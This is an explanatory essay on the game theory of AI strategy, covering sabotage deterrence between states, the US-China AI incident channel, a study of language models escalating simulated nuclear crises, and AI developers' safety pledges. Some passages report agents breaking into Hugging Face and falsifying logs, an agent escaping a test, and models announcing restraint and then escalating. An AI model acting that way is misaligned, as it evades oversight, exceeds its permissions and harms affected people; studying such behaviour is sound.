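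Judging this threat requires a forecast of how long a recursion would take. If a government needs two months to detect a recursion, one to decide what to do and one to carry out the sabotage, it can stop a recursion that takes a year, but not one that takes three months. An earlier line would give it more time, but would also forbid activities that are more common and more useful. More states would then be tempted to cross the line, and the threatener would have more doubt about whether to attack.

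### Whether an attack would be worthwhile

If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the danger, a promise of sabotage is closer to what Schelling called a warning than to a threat, because the saboteur would be protecting itself. The saboteur wouldn't need a penalty or a reputation to make its intentions believable. A threat of nuclear retaliation is less believable, since destroying an enemy's cities can't restore one's own.

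Whether this holds depends on the chance *p* that the rival will gain dominance if nobody interferes, the chance *s* that an attack would prevent it, the loss *L* from the rival's dominance, and the loss *C* from retaliation and anything else the attack brings about.

1. Doing nothing leads to an expected loss of *pL*.
2. An attack reduces that loss by *psL*, but adds *C*.
3. The attack is therefore worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C*/(*sL*).

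The figures below are invented, with *L* set at 1,000.

| Response | Chance it would work | Loss from carrying it out | Worthwhile if the chance of dominance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 5% | 2 | 4% |
| Overt cyberattack | 20% | 40 | 20% |
| Missile strikes | 50% | 300 | 60% |

Covert sabotage is the mildest response and the easiest to believe, since states already spy on and hack one another, but it is also the least likely to stop the project. Critics and proponents can therefore both sound convincing. They disagree about whether a state would go further than sabotage.

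In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argues that the threat to strike a rival's AI project isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the loss from a strike big enough to work could exceed the loss from the rival's dominance, in which case no value of *p* would justify the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the exposed data centres as evidence that conventional means would be enough. Their argument is more persuasive for a project concentrated in a few huge buildings than for one spread over dozens of sites.

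Wildeford and Delaney question *p* and *L* instead. They note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and they doubt that either could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that the leading companies are planning for a recursion. Nobody has yet observed a full one, so a government would have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, together with Abecassis, also doubt that governments will see the danger in time to consider drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks.

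### What a state gains by holding back

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make what may be the most damaging objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Suppose dominance is worth 100 and sabotage would stop nine attempts out of ten. If stopping and being sabotaged are both worth 0, continuing is worth 10 on average, so even a threat that is 90 per cent reliable doesn't deter.

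The objection is less convincing if a state can give up the recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry. Suppose the rest is worth 30.

| What sabotage destroys | Average value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AI industry | 10 | 30 |
| Only the forbidden project | 37 | 30 |

The state holds back if sabotage would destroy the whole industry, but it races if sabotage would destroy only the forbidden project, because a failed bid still leaves it with 30. This creates a conflict within MAIM, since precise sabotage does less harm to bystanders and is less likely to start a war, but its precision also makes it a weaker punishment.

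The money wasted on a failed project could make up the difference. If racing required an extra investment worth 20, its average value in the second row would fall to 17, and the state would hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a bid for superintelligence, because it might slow the project down or push it towards safer methods. A rival that carries on regardless would also reveal its intentions. These advantages are real but more modest than preventing the bid.

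A state that holds back to protect its data centres from sabotage also needs to know that its rivals are holding back, or it risks being dominated by them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore puts more weight on mutual restraint and assurance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary states won't accept voluntary halts without a way to detect and stop cheating. Both positions require evidence that the other side has complied, but they differ on whether states should use sabotage to enforce the agreement.

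The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM fails because it doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium. If this means the game has no equilibrium, the claim is false for any game with finitely many players and choices, because Nash proved that such games always have one if players can randomize among their choices. The more serious worry is that restraint by every state may not be an equilibrium.

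### Reasons to strike early or hide

A state that expects sabotage has reason to bury its data centres, divide its project among many sites or conceal it, but this could prompt a rival to attack before the work is finished. Suppose that moving underground would cut the chance of a successful missile strike from 50 to 10 per cent. With the earlier figures, a strike after the move would never be worthwhile. A rival that put the chance of dominance at 70 per cent would gain 50 by attacking before the move and nothing by waiting.

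Because of this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They also argue that building underground would take years longer and leave the site open to attack in the meantime. But a government that followed this advice would leave its most valuable technology exposed to foreign attack and to ordinary thieves and spies. It could also easily find an innocent reason for better security.

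Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but they say the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Their reply is fair about the underlying fear, but it doesn't excuse measures that would increase that fear, as preparing openly to sabotage other countries' data centres could. Whether MAIM reduces the danger overall depends mostly on how much inspection comes with it.

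*The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes an alternative that reduces the reason to attack. It draws on the Cold War practice of making forces more resilient and applies it to AI. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less to fear from coming second. In the example above, if resilience cut *L* from 1,000 to 200, neither an overt cyberattack nor a missile strike would be worthwhile, and covert sabotage would be worthwhile only if the chance of dominance were above 20 per cent. This approach suits a world in which an AI lead brings large advantages that rivals could withstand. It would offer little protection if the first superintelligence could disarm everyone else.

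### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other. After a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, each government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The announcements use different names for the technology, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and the Chinese text keeps the usual term. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese State Council said it would take place in November. Neither quoted passage limits what either country may develop.

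Xi said at the summit that AI should always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

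In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that each side could use the channel to report an autonomous AI agent that had broken into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks, and thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

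Such a channel could make a government less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. An AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks a foreign data centre might look exactly like the overt cyberattack that Hendrycks and colleagues list. A prompt warning would give the victim a reason to wait before retaliating. But a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident, so the warning needs evidence that a guilty government couldn't easily produce. Computer logs may not be enough. VOA cites reports that when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

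The governments were still working on the arrangement in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had been established and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

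Sharing test methods could eventually help with verification, because the two sides would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability before they could forbid it. A larger agreement may not come soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits now.

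### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments may increasingly use AI systems to interpret one another's threats, so it is useful to know how those systems handle a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this with a game that draws explicitly on Schelling. Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

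On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted simultaneously. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

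| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of tactical nuclear weapons, so this figure may include some games in which models made that threat without using any nuclear weapon. All-out war happened in three games, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. An accident then turned each into all-out war, much as Schelling feared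 that a crisis might get out of control.

Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made an opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The models seemed to learn from one another's past behavior. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents concluded that they could safely escalate. In one game with a deadline, it kept up this pattern for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th, just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. The chain-store example from an earlier section may explain the change, since a player no longer benefits from a reputation for restraint once there are no later rounds.

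Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which had rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One game per pair is too little evidence for a general rule. The actions the models were credibly expected to take seem to have mattered more than how credible the models were.

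The rules and instructions explain some of the aggression, because they gave a model that followed them good reason to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough territory won. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides reached all-out war on the same turn. One leader was described as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again.

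The game is also a limited test of Schelling's theory. According to Payne's appendix, a model saw its opponent's announcement only after both had moved, so the announcement could influence only later turns. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 62 to 85 per cent of games, depending on the model, but the models had no way to bind themselves.

Payne cites two other studies with similar findings. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simpler conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms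 control.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. He also suggests that the models lacked the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons, but they are a reason to test an AI adviser with several deadlines and descriptions of the same crisis before relying on it.

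## Judging pledges of restraint by AI developers

Companies developing advanced AI are like rival states in that each fears others will pull ahead if it slows down. They can't lawfully sabotage one another, so they have relied on pledges to hold back, add safeguards or let outsiders check their work. Courts don't enforce most of these pledges. Readers can judge a pledge by asking whether the company would lose anything by breaking it, whether outsiders can see a breach, who can release the company from it, and whether it depends on what rivals do.

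### When caution needs only reassurance

Suppose developers A and B each choose between racing and caution, which means finishing the safety work before building the next model. The payoffs (A, B) are illustrative.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Developers A and B both prefer joint caution to a joint race, but each does worst if it is cautious while the other races. Joint caution and a joint race are both equilibria. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *p*, caution gives A an average payoff of 4*p* and racing gives 2 + *p*, so A should be cautious if *p* is above two-thirds. Good evidence that B will be cautious can therefore lead A to be cautious without any punishment for racing.

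If the payoff for racing alone is instead 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market, racing gives A an average of 2 + 3*p*. This is more than the 4*p* A gets on average from caution, no matter how sure A is that B will be cautious. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both race. A penalty above 1 for racing would turn it back into a game like the first one, and a penalty above 2 would make caution the better choice whatever B did.

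Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as playing the second game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that supporters of racing see it that way too, but argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning, neglect the dangers of rushing and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, racing alone may be worth 3 after all.

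*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even a very large danger would not by itself stop a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage and a disaster would hit everyone. A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose company B is going to race, and company A would gain 2 by joining in but lose 100 in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent whether or not A joins in, A's expected loss is 10 either way, so A races to gain the 2. It would still race if the loss were 1,000. But if the loss were 100 and A's joining in raised the chance to 15 per cent, A's expected loss would rise by 5, which is more than it would gain, so it should hold back. Much of the disagreement about pledges is therefore about whether one company's restraint makes a disaster less likely or only changes who causes it.

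### How knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

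Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own.

1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*.
2. It would have won anyway one time in *n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail, so it loses *ε*/*n*.
3. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

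With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 2, *s* is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. Now suppose both teams can see both capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing a level just under 0.2. It would do so, because losing is worth nothing to it and winning would give it nearly a 20 per cent chance of success. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps in capability, the risk of disaster is 42 per cent.

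The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *µ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Less enmity or fewer teams usually makes them safer too. In the last row, the teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own, because cutting corners matters more than skill and they are not bitter enemies.

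In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish their models' test scores. Armstrong's model leaves out a lot, including any chance to make agreements, but it gives a reason to be careful about what a pledge reveals, because the dangerous knowledge in it is about capability. In the earlier table, evidence of B's caution reassures A, and an inspector could provide that evidence without revealing how far B has got.

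### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

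Keeping this promise would have removed a team from the race and reduced enmity, both of which usually lower the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*. But OpenAI would have decided for itself which rivals were value-aligned and how close they were. A company that wanted to keep competing could say that a rival had only a 40 per cent chance of success. Nobody could prove it wrong, and no rival could enforce the promise.

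Some years later, OpenAI still valued the clause as a signal, citing it as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 the company published new principles without the clause, as Euronews (2026) reported. The promise had never had a test that outsiders could recognise, so OpenAI suffered little beyond some bad publicity for dropping it.

By contrast, under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy on severe risks, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths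 or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the clause's critics, according to Fortune (2025). There is a case for the clause, because a promise of unconditional caution invites rivals to take advantage. The duty to announce any change would also make a retreat visible. But staying a little safer than the least careful developer is a weak standard. If OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95 per cent of attempts at misuse and a rival released a system that stopped 40 per cent, that standard alone would let OpenAI drop to 41. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to the most dangerous capabilities.

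### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge was stronger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This promise didn't depend on what rivals did. Anthropic (2026) says the policy helped push it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

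Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher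 levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's intent.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Both conditions were easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage against its competitors.

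Anthropic's argument is sound if rivals will race anyway and its own pause wouldn't reduce the danger. But it doesn't explain why the company first made the promise unconditional. The company could release itself from the promise, because the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Retreating openly was better than quietly redefining the thresholds, but it still makes Anthropic's next pledge harder to believe.

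The new version includes promises that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
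| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises are closer to what Schelling's theory recommends, because rivals can't exploit them as easily, but their conditions are hard to meet. The promise in the second row requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are five competitors, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of providing such evidence, the condition holds only about a third of the time. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither promise to delay applies. If several companies made the same promise, each might also wait for evidence from the others, which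 is the circularity in conditional promises described in an earlier section.

Two later revisions changed less. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, which does not add any obligation to pause. It also let the Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, which should make a breach somewhat easier to detect.

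### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the signatories included senior executives and that the statement only asked for help building tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. The text, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz), asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories' stated reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

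The letter bound nobody, but it is some evidence that the people building these systems would prefer joint caution to a joint race. However, a company that expected to race could have supported it just as easily. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. That step was the easiest to take alone, because being inspected doesn't slow a company down much. But the other two depend on it, because companies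 and governments can't rely on each other to keep to limits without a way to check.

Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that pledge by giving a team wide access or by commissioning a narrow review of one product.

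On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's permission to publish.

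OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, among them METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord gave OpenAI a respectable way to replace a stronger promise with a weaker one. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still go further.

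Altman's pledge was at least easy to check, because he had promised to match a rival and the rival then published its terms. Outsiders could compare the two, which nobody could have done for the 2018 charter.

Breaking a pledge may also hurt a company's standing with its staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race by staying near the front to set an example.

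### What law adds

A law binds a company more firmly than its own policy does, because the company can't withdraw the law. A law also binds competitors, which matters most to a company that would be cautious if it were sure others would be too. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits.

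An audit is useful only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a company could save $50 million by skipping safety work.

| Fine | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Worth skipping the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | Yes |
| $200 million | 10% | $20 million | Yes |
| $200 million | 50% | $100 million | No |

An audit that raises the chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent deters the company if the fine is $200 million but not if it is $1 million. For comparison, Outlook India reports that xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round. Bad publicity from a failed audit could add to the penalty, especially for a company that markets itself as careful.

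Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks also give them a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the *Preparedness Framework* to cover practices that go beyond legal requirements. Keeping the two separate lets a company experiment with stricter rules without risking a fine, but it may also leave the most ambitious promises unenforced. An auditor who checks only against a modest legal framework could approve a company that is abandoning a stronger public pledge.

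The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI don't think the present laws are enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the laboratories to work together and called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei asks for national legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

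### Coordination between competitors

An agreement among rivals to release better products more slowly closely resembles the agreements to limit output that antitrust law forbids. Customers would wait longer and might pay more, and the companies could call almost any convenient delay a safety measure. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. These concerns apply most to private limits on the pace of development and less to shared safety tests, because each company is free to compete once it passes.

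*Coordinated Pausing* proposed an earlier scheme in which developers would pause together if tests revealed dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that a laboratory should pause in that case, though the respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. In one version of the scheme, a single auditor tests several developers' models, so the companies needn't exchange plans directly. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and could take on a similar role. It could tell each company whether the other had kept its safeguards without revealing how close the other was to its next model. That would also reduce the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found when developers know a rival's capability. But an auditor that passed on commercial plans could help the companies collude.

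Slowing frontier AI development could also protect the leading companies. A newcomer can't overtake them if the rules limit how fast anyone may improve. Fixed costs are also harder for small firms to bear. A $5 million audit would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a firm earning $50 million, but 0.05 per cent for one earning $10 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as SB 53 does for most of its duties and as Anthropic recommends for its proposed industry-wide rules. The conflict between safety and competition is harder to remove. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less risk, but antitrust authorities exist partly to stop leading firms from merging.
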